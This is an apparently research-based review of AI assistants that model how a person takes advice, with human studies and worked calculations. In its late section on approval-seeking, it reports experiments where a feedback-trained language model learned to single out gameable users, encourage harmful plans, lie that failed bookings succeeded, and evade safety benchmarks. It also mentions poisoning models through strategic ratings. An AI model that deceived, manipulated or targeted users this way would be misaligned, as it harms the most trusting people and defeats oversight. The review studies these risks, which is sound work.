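Sixteen people then tested the assistant. Each built one house five times, first alone for practice and then, in varying order, alone again, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Without being told which assistant was which, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and the human at 4.0, on a scale starting at 1, with 90% confidence intervals of up to half a point either way. They also placed and broke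 significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to help real people towards an unknown goal, even though it trained only with simulated people. The evidence is weaker for advice, because a suggestion would still leave the person to place every block and so could not save work in the same way. The participants could also see a plan of the house, whereas the architect designing for new clients has none. An advising version could keep the same four outputs, with advice as the assistant's action, but the model of the person would need data on how people respond to suggestions.

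### Assistants based on language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chat assistants. The assistant's messages would be its actions, a written task description would be the hidden goal, and a language model would simulate the user. Another model would use the description to score the final result. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, training could encourage the assistant to ask a clarifying question even if the question did not advance the task directly.

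Several language-model systems from 2025 and 2026 have parts of this design. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) is closest to the framework of types. It assumes that each user has a fixed, hidden type, updates a belief over types after each message, and trains the model to maximize the expected total reward over the conversation. The model draws each reply from a policy that depends on the conversation and the belief, rather than comparing Q-values for candidate replies. The value function measures how good a situation is on average.

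*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) presents PUMA, a system that compares candidate replies. PUMA keeps a belief about the user's changing state, predicts how each reply would affect that state and scores the replies by their expected free energy. This score combines how desirable the predicted outcomes are with how much information the reply is expected to provide. Unlike the Q-values of a Bayes-adaptive planner, it can give value to a question whose answer could not change the advice, because it counts information in its own right. On healthcare dialogue benchmarks, PUMA tracked users' states better than strong language-model systems, and its conversations had better long-run outcomes.

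*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) optimizes replies for user satisfaction after five turns instead of one. A language model simulates either a child or an expert user, and a larger model judges whether that user would be satisfied. The method got the best five-turn results for both kinds of user, while each alternative worked well for only one. This shows that long-run training can adapt to differences between users, but because the experiment used two simulated users and a language model as the judge, it doesn't show that real children or experts would be more satisfied.

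Other systems remember the user without estimating the value of replies. *M2A* (2026) describes the user as a hidden state, as in a partially observable MDP, but approximates the belief about that state with a bank of stored text and images. The model then replies using the latest message and this memory. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a language model reads a user's past messages and lists up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond. This list is a single estimate of the user's type in ordinary words, without probabilities.

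| System | What it knows about the person | Does it compute Q-values? |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptPool | One estimated type | Not when choosing; it follows a stored policy |
| AdaptDQN | One estimated type | Yes |
| Dave and colleagues | A belief or a summary of the history | Yes, by planning |
| AssistanceZero | The raw history | Yes, during search |
| *Know You Before You Speak* | A belief about a changing state | No, but it scores each reply by its predicted effects |
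| *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* | A belief over fixed types | No, but it trains for long-run reward |
| *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* | The conversation | No, but it trains for five-turn satisfaction |
| *M2A* | Stored memories | No |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | A written list of preferences | No |

Knowing about the person is not enough to choose good advice. After one refusal in the small task, a system with a good memory could infer that the person is probably a sceptic, but it could not decide from that alone whether to try R again.

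## Tests with human participants

Researchers have tested most of the advising methods above only on simulated people, often using the same response formula to simulate the people and to predict their actions. A good result then shows that the assistant plans well if its model of the person is right, but not that the model describes real people. Studies with human participants have so far tested only parts of the method.

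### Whether people move towards AI advice

Pension choices are a good test of how far people move towards AI advice, because people can partly follow a recommendation. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 employed adults in South Korea who choose how to invest their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI-generated recommendation and could then revise the portfolio. A bonus depended on how well the final portfolio performed.

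Each participant saw one of two recommendations, aggressive or conservative, chosen at random. The researchers scored every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. On average, people who saw the aggressive recommendation scored 0.37 higher than those who saw the conservative one. The gap would have been about 0 if everyone had ignored the advice and 1 if everyone had copied it.

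Overall, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested change. Every participant received advice, so the tests don't show how many would have revised their portfolios without it. But the advice was randomly assigned, so the 0.37 gap is good evidence that the advice itself mattered. Adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference.

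These results don't fit the three response formulas described earlier, which all treat adopting advice as all or nothing. With α = 0.37, accept-or-fall-back would produce the same average gap, but 37% of people would copy the recommendation and the rest would do what they had planned. Suppose someone plans to put 20% of their pension in shares and the assistant recommends 60%. Under the formulas, this person would choose either 20% or 60%, whereas many of Choi and colleagues' participants would probably have chosen something near 40%. The difference matters for advice about amounts, such as drug doses or stock levels, but not for a choice between L and R.

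The experiment also can't show whether people have stable types. That requires several responses from each person, and each participant saw only one recommendation.

The study by Choi and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people refuse advice because they think they have a better plan. Participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was clearly better than the recommended one revised their portfolio as much as others did, but less of their revision was toward the recommendation. However, the researchers asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some participants may have been justifying what they had already done.

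People can also move towards advice without benefiting from it. The aggressive recommendation led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but the researchers detected no difference in return relative to risk. The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in spring 2024, and people may respond differently to newer systems.

### Inferring a goal and helping with it

Fern and colleagues ran an early test of the kitchen assistant described above. They asked 12 computer science graduate students to play two games with an assistant that assigned a probability to each goal the student might have.

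In the first game, players fetched an object, such as wood or gold, from a grid in which they had to open a door to enter each cell. Players lost one point for each door they opened, but none for doors the assistant opened. In the second game, players cooked one of seven dishes. The assistant could fetch ingredients, mix them and heat them, but it could not pour them into the bowl or put them back on the shelf.

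The program gave the player a goal but hid it from the assistant. Fern and colleagues assigned the goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds partway through. The assistant chose its actions with one of the two heuristics described earlier, either averaging Q-values across goals or assuming it would give no further help.

The table gives the cost to the player as a share of the lowest possible cost without help.

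| Game | Averaging Q-values | Assuming no further help |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Kitchen | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The assistant saved players about half the work in the door game and 40% in the kitchen. If it had known the goal in the door game, it could have reduced the work to 0.22 of the unassisted amount, so it achieved 65% to 70% of the possible saving. It did less well in the kitchen because many recipes shared ingredients. Fetching the wrong ingredient would have made work for the player, so the assistant often waited.

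Fern and colleagues compared the results with a calculated best plan instead of measuring how people played without help. Real players would not always have found that plan, so the assistant may have saved them more work than the table suggests. The study also had no assistant that helped without inferring the goal, so it shows that the whole system was useful but not how much of the benefit came from the inference.

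Averaging Q-values did no better than assuming no further help, even though the second heuristic would never recommend R at the start of the small task. The games probably didn't expose this weakness because opening the right door helps the player whatever the assistant does next. (In the kitchen, the comparison was also imperfect, because the assistant approximated the Q-values with ones that ignored its own future help.)

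The door game resembles advising in that the assistant could open a door but could not make the player go through it. Some players kept to a fixed path whichever door was open, while others were more flexible. This is similar to the difference between the sceptic and the follower, but the assistant had no types to represent it. It did use each completed game to refine a general model of how the player behaved, which may have captured some of the difference.

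### Choosing what kind of help to give

Fern and colleagues' assistant calculated its Q-values from a model of the game. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues instead learned Q-values from people's responses to different kinds of help.

Their participants decided which of two sets of exercises was better for a fictional person. Somebody who wanted to become more flexible, for example, would do better with pilates than with rope skipping. For each question, the system could offer

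- no help;
- an explanation without a recommendation;
- a recommendation with an explanation;
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

The researchers collected answers from 142 people, choosing the kind of help largely at random, then calculated a Q-value for each kind of help in 64 situations. The situations differed in which of four concepts the question tested, whether the AI's suggestion was correct, how well the person had done on three initial questions, how well they had done so far on this concept, and whether their "need for cognition", a measure of how much somebody enjoys demanding thought, was high or low. With 24 questions per person, there were about 13 answers for each of the 256 Q-values.

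One policy aimed for correct answers. It used a discount factor of 0, so each Q-value was an estimate of the chance that the person would answer the current question correctly. Another policy, with a discount factor of 0.99, aimed to improve how well people would do later without help.

In the first experiment, 316 people either used one of these policies or received a recommendation and explanation for every question. People answered significantly more questions correctly with the accuracy policy than with recommendations on every question, whether their need for cognition was high (p = 0.0003) or low (p = 0.01). Those with a high need for cognition answered 75% correctly with the accuracy policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. Buçinca and colleagues report that the advantage over the AI is significant (p = 0.006), although it is only slightly larger than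 the standard error they give for the 75%.

A second experiment with 964 people added two comparisons: always giving an explanation without a recommendation, and choosing the help at random. The accuracy policy beat all three alternatives.

However, the system knew whether the AI's suggestion was correct, which a real adviser would not know. The accuracy policy tended to show correct recommendations and withhold wrong ones. An adviser that knew its suggestion was wrong could recommend the other set of exercises instead. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the design is unrealistic and say that it made the results easier to interpret. A press notice from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes the system as accounting for "how confident the AI model is", but a real confidence estimate would sometimes be wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller.

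The experiments also don't show that adapting to the type of person caused the improvement. The system measured need for cognition with a four-question survey instead of inferring it from behaviour. When the aim was accuracy, the two groups' policies did not differ significantly in how often they chose each kind of help (p = 0.10). The researchers never gave people the policy designed for the other group, which would have tested whether the match mattered. The system's running record of each person's performance on each concept is closer to type inference, but neither experiment isolated its effect.

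Results were weaker for the policy that planned ahead, although here the two groups' policies did differ significantly (p = 0.002). In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = 0.02), but not detectably more than with constant recommendations. The advantage over the accuracy policy did not replicate in the larger experiment.

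*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, suggests that the system had too few good options. Q-values can only rank the available options, and the researchers knew of only one kind of help that a previous study had shown to improve learning, an explanation without a recommendation.

People with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely as the others to press the button for help, a difference that an adviser could use. Offering help on request is almost the same as saying nothing if the person rarely presses the button.

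### Narrowing the person's options

An assistant can also influence a decision by changing which actions are available. *Adapting Interaction Environments to Diverse Users through Online Action Set Selection* (Mahmud, Rosman and colleagues, 2014) considers people who differ in how well they perform with the same interface. The system keeps a belief over hidden types of user and offers each person a personalized set of actions. These types describe people's performance with an interface, not how they respond to advice.

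In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a system without types on a much larger scale. Their 1,600 participants each played ten games in which they tried to contain a wildfire on a 10 × 10 map. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to extinguish, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring tiles. The player lost a point for every tile that caught fire.

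A neural network trained to play the game gave each burning tile a Q-value. The system rescaled these values so that the best tile had 1 and the worst had 0, and it let the player choose any tile a for which

q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here q(a) is the rescaled value, W is a small random number, and ε controls how much choice the player has. Suppose four tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0. Without W, the player can choose between the first two if ε = 0.1 and among the first three if ε = 0.2. At ε = 1 every tile is available, and at ε = 0 the player has to pick the tile with the highest network value.

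Players scored best with ε at about 0.1, beating people playing without restrictions by 29.65% and the network playing alone by 2.31% (p = 0.01). The gain over the network is more surprising, because the network was much better at the game than unaided people. Perhaps people corrected some of its mistakes when it rated several tiles almost equally. But choosing the best of many settings and measuring its advantage on the same games tends to exaggerate that advantage, which matters more for a gain of 2% than for one of 30%.

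The study is good evidence that Q-values can improve people's decisions over many steps, but much weaker evidence about advice, because players could not choose a tile that the system had removed. In the small task, a system that removed L from both states would get 1 point for everyone, including the sceptic. Acceptance would no longer matter, so inferring it would not improve the system's score. The network's Q-values also did not depend on the person.

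Straitouri and colleagues used one value of ε for all players. They also designed a search for a good value, which tries several, discards the ranges that give poor results and looks more closely at the rest. One run of this search on data from the study used 30,000 game results. An assistant could not find a personal setting this way for someone who plays ten games, so it would need a prior from other players. The study cost £5,280, which helps explain why researchers often use simulated people.

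### Which parts have human evidence

The four studies with the most detailed results each leave out a different part of the method.

| Study | What the system knew about the person | Values it used | How it influenced the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern and colleagues | A belief over goals and a model of their behaviour | Q-values averaged over goals, or simulated costs | Acted in the game |
| Buçinca and colleagues | A survey score and past accuracy | Q-values learned from people's answers | Chose the kind of help |
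| Straitouri and colleagues | Nothing | Q-values of a network playing alone | Removed options |
| Choi and colleagues | Nothing | None | Gave one recommendation |

There is good evidence that people move towards AI advice, at least for a single financial decision. Fern and colleagues' games and the test in which 16 people built houses with AssistanceZero also provide evidence that an assistant can infer a person's hidden goal well enough to be useful, though in both cases the assistant did some of the work itself. The warehouse trial at Alibaba provides field evidence that changing a recommendation people would probably overrule can improve results, but the system adapted its recommendations to the order, not to an inferred type of worker.

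None of these studies tested the central step, in which the assistant learns from a person's responses how they take advice and adjusts its recommendations. They also did not compare type-optimal with task-optimal advice, or averaging values with averaging policies, when the person could refuse. Only calculations and simulations support the claim that an assistant should sometimes choose advice for what the person's response will reveal.

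A study could isolate type inference by giving every participant the same assistant but letting it update its belief about the participant's type for only half of them. The effect might be hard to detect. In the small task at even odds, an assistant that never updates its belief should always recommend R at the start, which earns an average of 0.65 points per round. An assistant that already knew everyone's type would earn 0.68. If each participant played ten rounds, the study would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. An assistant that had to learn the types would gain less, so the study would need even more people. The effect would be easier to detect in a task where the wrong advice for a type does more harm.

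## Wrong types, changing people and advice that exploits a type

The calculations so far assume that one of the assistant's types fits the person, that this type continues to fit, and that the assistant is maximizing what is good for the person. Any of these assumptions can fail without the assistant's estimates showing it.

### A person who matches no type

Suppose the person in the small task has α = 0.55, while the assistant still considers only the follower (α = 0.9) and the sceptic (α = 0.2). For this person, advising R at the start is worth 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55² = 0.5275 points, slightly more than the 0.5 from advising L.

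If the assistant keeps advising R, each acceptance at the start multiplies the odds of "follower" by 4.5 and each refusal divides them by 8. The average change in the logarithm of the odds per response is

0.55 · ln 4.5 − 0.45 · ln 8 = −0.11

The belief therefore drifts towards "sceptic", and responses in the second state push it the same way. Once the probability of "follower" falls below 1/7, an assistant using the QMDP rule switches to L. The belief then stops changing, and the person gets 0.5 points in every later round. If the assistant starts from even odds, one refusal is enough to cause the switch, so 45% of people with α = 0.55 stop getting the better advice after the first round. If the rounds continue, everyone with α = 0.55 eventually stops getting it.

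The assistant can also become confident in the wrong type, because Bayes' rule compares the types only with one another. Suppose it advises R at the start of 20 rounds, whatever it believes, and the person accepts 11 times. Counting only these responses, the belief in "sceptic" is then 90%. But a sceptic would accept 11 or more of 20 suggestions only about once in 1,800 attempts, and a follower would accept 11 or fewer only about once in 17,000. Neither type is plausible, but normalisation hides this. A designer could catch the problem by comparing how often the person accepts with how often the favoured type would be expected to. The check works only while the assistant is still advising R, because the person's response to L is exactly what either type would give.

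De Peuter and Kaski saw the same problem when they simulated an assistant with an incomplete sample of types. Late in each episode, the assistant had little uncertainty left but a large error in the goal it had inferred. Advice still beat automation in this case. They did not test errors in the response model, although they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a human.

In the small task, the belief drifts towards a type whose best advice doesn't suit the person only when α is between 0.5 and about 0.59, and these people lose at most about 0.05 points per round. For everyone else between the two types, it drifts towards a type whose best advice also suits them. Harm arises when the type that best predicts a person's responses is not the type whose advice suits them. Ghosh and colleagues proved a bound for small errors in the type, but it doesn't help when every available type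 is far from the person.

Adding a third type with α = 0.6 would make the assistant more willing to repeat advice after a refusal. With equal priors, R would still be worth 0.509 points on average after one refusal, so the assistant would recommend it again.

A bad set of types can even stop an agent from ever completing its task. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes an agent that has to choose the same action as another player, who alternates L, R, L, R. The agent considers only one type for that player, which alternates R, L, R, L. The agent therefore picks the wrong action at every step and expects each one to succeed. The paper calls a set of types "critical" if it can trap an agent in this way.

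Inaccurate types do not always prevent the agent from completing its task, though. In a second version, the agent's types are "always R" and "L, R, R, repeated". Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the other player's second move will be R, so the agent completes the task by then.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest adding a model that learns from the other player's behaviour. As its predictions improve, the belief shifts towards it, and if it learns the true behaviour, the set stops being critical. For an adviser, this could be an extra type whose α is the person's acceptance rate so far. After 11 acceptances in 20, this type would predict the person far better than the follower or the sceptic. But it can learn about acceptance only from advice the person might refuse, so it would not help an assistant that had already settled on L. Their guarantees also concern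 finishing a task, not getting the highest reward.

### Overestimating how often people accept

Dieckow and Murena tested an assistant that had the wrong acceptance probability for their simulated grid-walkers. Results worsened most when the assistant greatly overestimated that probability.

An earlier result by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explains why underestimating α is safer than overestimating it. They proved that the best advice for a given α is also the best worst-case advice for a person whose adherence could be anything from α upwards. If the assistant underestimates α, the true value lies within that range, so the person does at least as well as the assistant expects and, on average, no worse than they would alone. These guarantees don't hold if the assistant overestimates α, because it may lead the person into situations where they need further advice but ignore it.

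Underestimating can still lose more points than overestimating. In the small task, treating a follower as a sceptic loses 0.36 points, while treating a sceptic as a follower loses 0.06. Overestimating becomes the worse mistake if the wrong move in the second state loses 21 points. An assistant that assumes full acceptance then leaves a sceptic with an average of −1.16 points instead of 0.5, while one that wrongly assumes the worst about a fully compliant person loses only 0.5 points. When a task contains states that are dangerous for someone acting alone, a designer should therefore choose a low estimate of α, provided the assistant knows what the person does unaided.

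Dieckow and Murena also tried their belief-based assistant with a user who acted at random. The assistant did about as well as task-optimal advice, which they take as a sign that it is robust to a wrong model. This is weak evidence, because if the random user ignored the advice completely, every assistant would have had the same average result. A harder test would use people who respond to advice in a way the formula excludes, such as the pension savers in the study by Choi and colleagues, who often moved about halfway towards a recommendation.

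### A person who changes

If the assistant assumes that types are fixed, the order of the responses doesn't affect its belief. Suppose one person refuses R ten times and then accepts it ten times, while another accepts it ten times and then refuses it ten times. From these responses alone, the assistant reaches odds of 315 to 1 against "follower" for both people, so it treats both as sceptics. But the first may have learned to trust the assistant and the second may have given up on it, so they need different advice now.

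Strong early evidence also makes a change in the person hard to notice. After ten acceptances in a row, the odds that the person is a follower are 3.4 million to 1. If the person then stops listening, the assistant switches to L only after nine straight refusals.

Even a few days of use can change how people see an AI system. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model in a 15–20-minute conversation every day for five days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third group's had no personal information. Repeated exposure changed how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. These are perceptions, not acceptance rates, but they suggest that an estimate made on the first day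 may be out of date by the fifth, even if the assistant doesn't adapt to the person.

One remedy is to let old evidence fade. Suppose the assistant assumes a 5% chance between rounds that the person's type is drawn afresh from the prior:

b ← 0.95 · b + 0.05 · 0.5

Now, even after a long run of acceptances, the belief in "follower" is only about 97% before the next response, and three refusals in a row make the assistant switch to L. After the switch, the belief now drifts back towards one half, so the assistant tries R again after four rounds of L. This lets it recover from misjudging a follower, but it also means that real sceptics occasionally get bad advice.

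Advice may itself change people, but fading treats change as something that happens regardless of the advice. Dieckow and Murena observed rationing of suggestions when acceptance decayed. This makes sense if the suggestions cause the decay, because staying silent would not preserve acceptance that fell only with time.

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, put this into a more general model for health apps, which recommend at most one treatment a day and may recommend nothing. With one treatment, the model is

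xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + b · uₜ + c · dₜ + noise

P(adherence after a recommendation) = σ(xₜ + μ)

Here x is the patient's current capacity to engage, u is 1 on days when the app makes a recommendation, and d is 1 if the patient follows it. The parameter a sets how much capacity carries over to the next day. The effect of receiving a recommendation is b, since a recommendation can be a burden whether or not the patient follows it. The further effect of doing the treatment is c, since treatment can be tiring or form a habit. Finally, μ sets how readily patients follow this particular treatment.

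Take a patient with a = 0.8, b = −0.5, c = 0.3 and μ = 0, who finds requests tiring but gains some capacity from following them. If we ignore the noise and replace each response with its average, the long-run results are:

| Recommendation | Chance of adherence each time | Treatments followed per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| Every second day | 28.5% | 14.2 |
| Every third day | 37.6% | 12.5 |

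Asking the patient half as often leads to two-thirds more treatment. An assistant that assumes types are fixed and asks every day would conclude that this patient rarely accepts advice, even though its daily asking partly causes the low acceptance.

In this model, the patient's type is the set of fixed parameters a, b, c and μ, while the acceptance probability can change daily. Pulick and colleagues prove that if the app keeps choosing some recommendations at random, it can learn the parameters with errors that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T days. They tested their planning algorithm on synthetic patients based on a trial that aimed to reduce sitting at work. In the worst cases, its average shortfall from the best possible result was one-third to one-half of the next-best method's. Simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient, so planning around these effects isn't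 always worth the effort.

The model assumes the app can observe x directly, for example through daily questions. Most advisers cannot see a person's trust or fatigue and would have to infer it, perhaps with a nested particle filter like the one Zhu and colleagues used to track forgetful people's memories. A planner that knows how advice changes people can also choose advice because it makes them more compliant later. Whether that helps them depends on what the planner is maximizing.

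### When approval becomes the goal

De Peuter and Kaski warn in their ethical statement that an assistant with a highly accurate model of a person could use it to weaken that person's control, for example by exploiting their biases. The method does not prevent this, because the planner maximizes whatever reward the designer provides.

Suppose the assistant in the small task earns 1 point whenever the person plays L in the second state, a move that loses the person a point. The assistant also loses 0.5 points each time the person refuses its advice. With a follower, its best plan is to advise R at the start and then L. This earns the assistant an average of 0.78 points and leaves the person with −0.76, compared with 0.5 without advice. With a sceptic, the same plan would lose the assistant 0.32 points, so it advises L at the start, which is also the best advice for a sceptic.

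If one user in 50 is a follower, the other 98% get perfect advice. On average, users are only 0.025 points worse off than without help, so the serious harm to followers, who trust the assistant most, would barely show in an average score.

In 2024, an experiment showed that language models could learn a strategy like this without anyone designing it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned to

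- encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs;
- claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed;
- leave out the risks when users were unsure about a harmful choice;
- agree with users' political views, however extreme.

The researchers then made only some users in the first setting "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded honest advice. The conversations contained clues about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from these clues, without an explicit list of types. It encouraged their harmful plans and treated the other users properly.

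Adding ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking task, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

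The study shows that approval can reward targeting, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues used no real users, chose settings where they expected trouble and describe one of those settings as unrealistic. The model they trained is now old, but their explanation doesn't depend on the model. If a small group rewards harmful advice and the system can recognise its members, the system earns the highest reward by treating them differently.

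*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and these signs were associated with a greater risk that the AI would distort the user's beliefs or otherwise undermine their control. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 300,000 such conversations. The association doesn't show that the assistant singles these users out. The study also notes that people who realise they acted against their own values may never return to say so, so training on ratings would miss some of the harm.

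*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on decisions about public policy, finance and health, some with real stakes. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The distinction is useful for advisers because a system can try to manipulate someone and fail, or change their mind by legitimate means. Neither measure would detect a strategy targeted at one type of person if researchers looked only at averages across all participants.

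*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a few ordinary users can also use strategic ratings of a model's outputs to insert false claims into the model, which then repeats them to everyone.

It is less clear how much a detailed model of the person adds to an AI system's influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns that a system with information about someone's biases and emotional weak points could craft the most persuasive message for them, or gradually shift their preferences in a profitable direction. The evidence on persuasion is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, and a 2025 study of political persuasion in which personalisation had a small effect compared with the choice of model,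 its training and its rhetorical strategy. Both studies concern persuasive messages. Knowing whom to target, which the model in the 2024 experiment learned, could matter more than knowing how to word the message.

A designer can reduce the incentive by rewarding the assistant for the person's outcomes instead of their acceptance or approval. When outcomes are hard to measure, outside raters are a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can't tailor its tactics to them, although it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Testers should also report results separately for each type, especially the most trusting one. In the small task, they would immediately see the follower's −0.76 points.

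### Whether the right to refuse protects people

The main argument that advice is safe is that people can turn it down, which should limit the harm from all three failures. De Peuter and Kaski, who make this argument, add that it holds "only if the agent is likely to reject bad advice".

For a single decision, the condition is easy to work out. Let q be the chance that the assistant's choice is better than the person's own, G the gain if it is and D the loss if it isn't. A system that acts by itself changes the result by an average of

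q · G − (1 − q) · D

If the person accepts good advice with probability r₁ and bad advice with probability r₂, advising changes the result by

q · r₁ · G − (1 − q) · r₂ · D

When r₁ and r₂ are equal, as in the accept-or-fall-back model with constant α, advice reduces the losses and gains from acting in the same proportion. Advice can turn a harmful system into a useful one only if people accept good advice more often than bad. The table uses q = 0.8, G = 1 and D = 3.

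| Arrangement | r₁ (good advice) | r₂ (bad advice) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts by itself | – | – | +0.20 |
| The person accepts nearly everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.18 |
| The person can tell good from bad | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.54 |
| The person finds bad advice more appealing | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.06 |

The people De Peuter and Kaski simulated resemble the third case. An assistant trained for approval would tend towards the fourth, because it learns which bad advice people like. In that case, advice is worse than either letting the same system act or giving no advice.

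People accept a lot of advice from AI systems. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 participants by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but doing so did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks later, and the rate was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. So people were somewhat more careful when more was at stake. r₂ can't be determined from this trial, because it did not compare how often people followed good and bad advice.

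Akbulut and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI system when its justification was poor. This suggests that r₂ can be low when the flaw is visible. A system that has learned to be convincing can give a good justification for bad advice, so people's scrutiny protects them better against careless mistakes than against exploitation. People also need to be able and willing to check the advice, as in the costly-evaluation model by Zhu and colleagues. In the simulated booking task, the user could not see that the booking had failed, so had no reason to object.

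Experience might teach people to reject bad advice, but some biases prevent this. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses among options and tends to overlook failures of an option they already believe in. If m is the success rate they expect, the chance that they register a failure is at most

C · (1 − m)ᵖ, with p > 1

Each success they register raises m. After n registered successes, 1 − m is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the chance of noticing the next failure shrinks like 1/nᵖ. These chances add up to a finite total however long the person continues. So, under mild conditions on their initial beliefs about the other options, they have a positive probability of never noticing a failure and staying with a worse option forever.

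Biechy and colleagues call this a "confirmation trap" and argue that a flattering assistant keeps people in it by confirming what they already expect. Their theorem covers only the person's own choices, so their claim about the assistant is unproven. They propose detecting the bias by making an option fail several times and watching whether the person abandons it. This may be acceptable in an experiment, but an adviser that did it would be harming people to learn their type.

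In a task with several steps, refusing advice can cause harm, as it does when a sceptic follows task-optimal advice into the second state and then ignores the advice given there. The right to refuse can't protect this person, because none of the suggestions is bad. The assistant has to protect them by knowing how often they are likely to listen before it suggests the first step.
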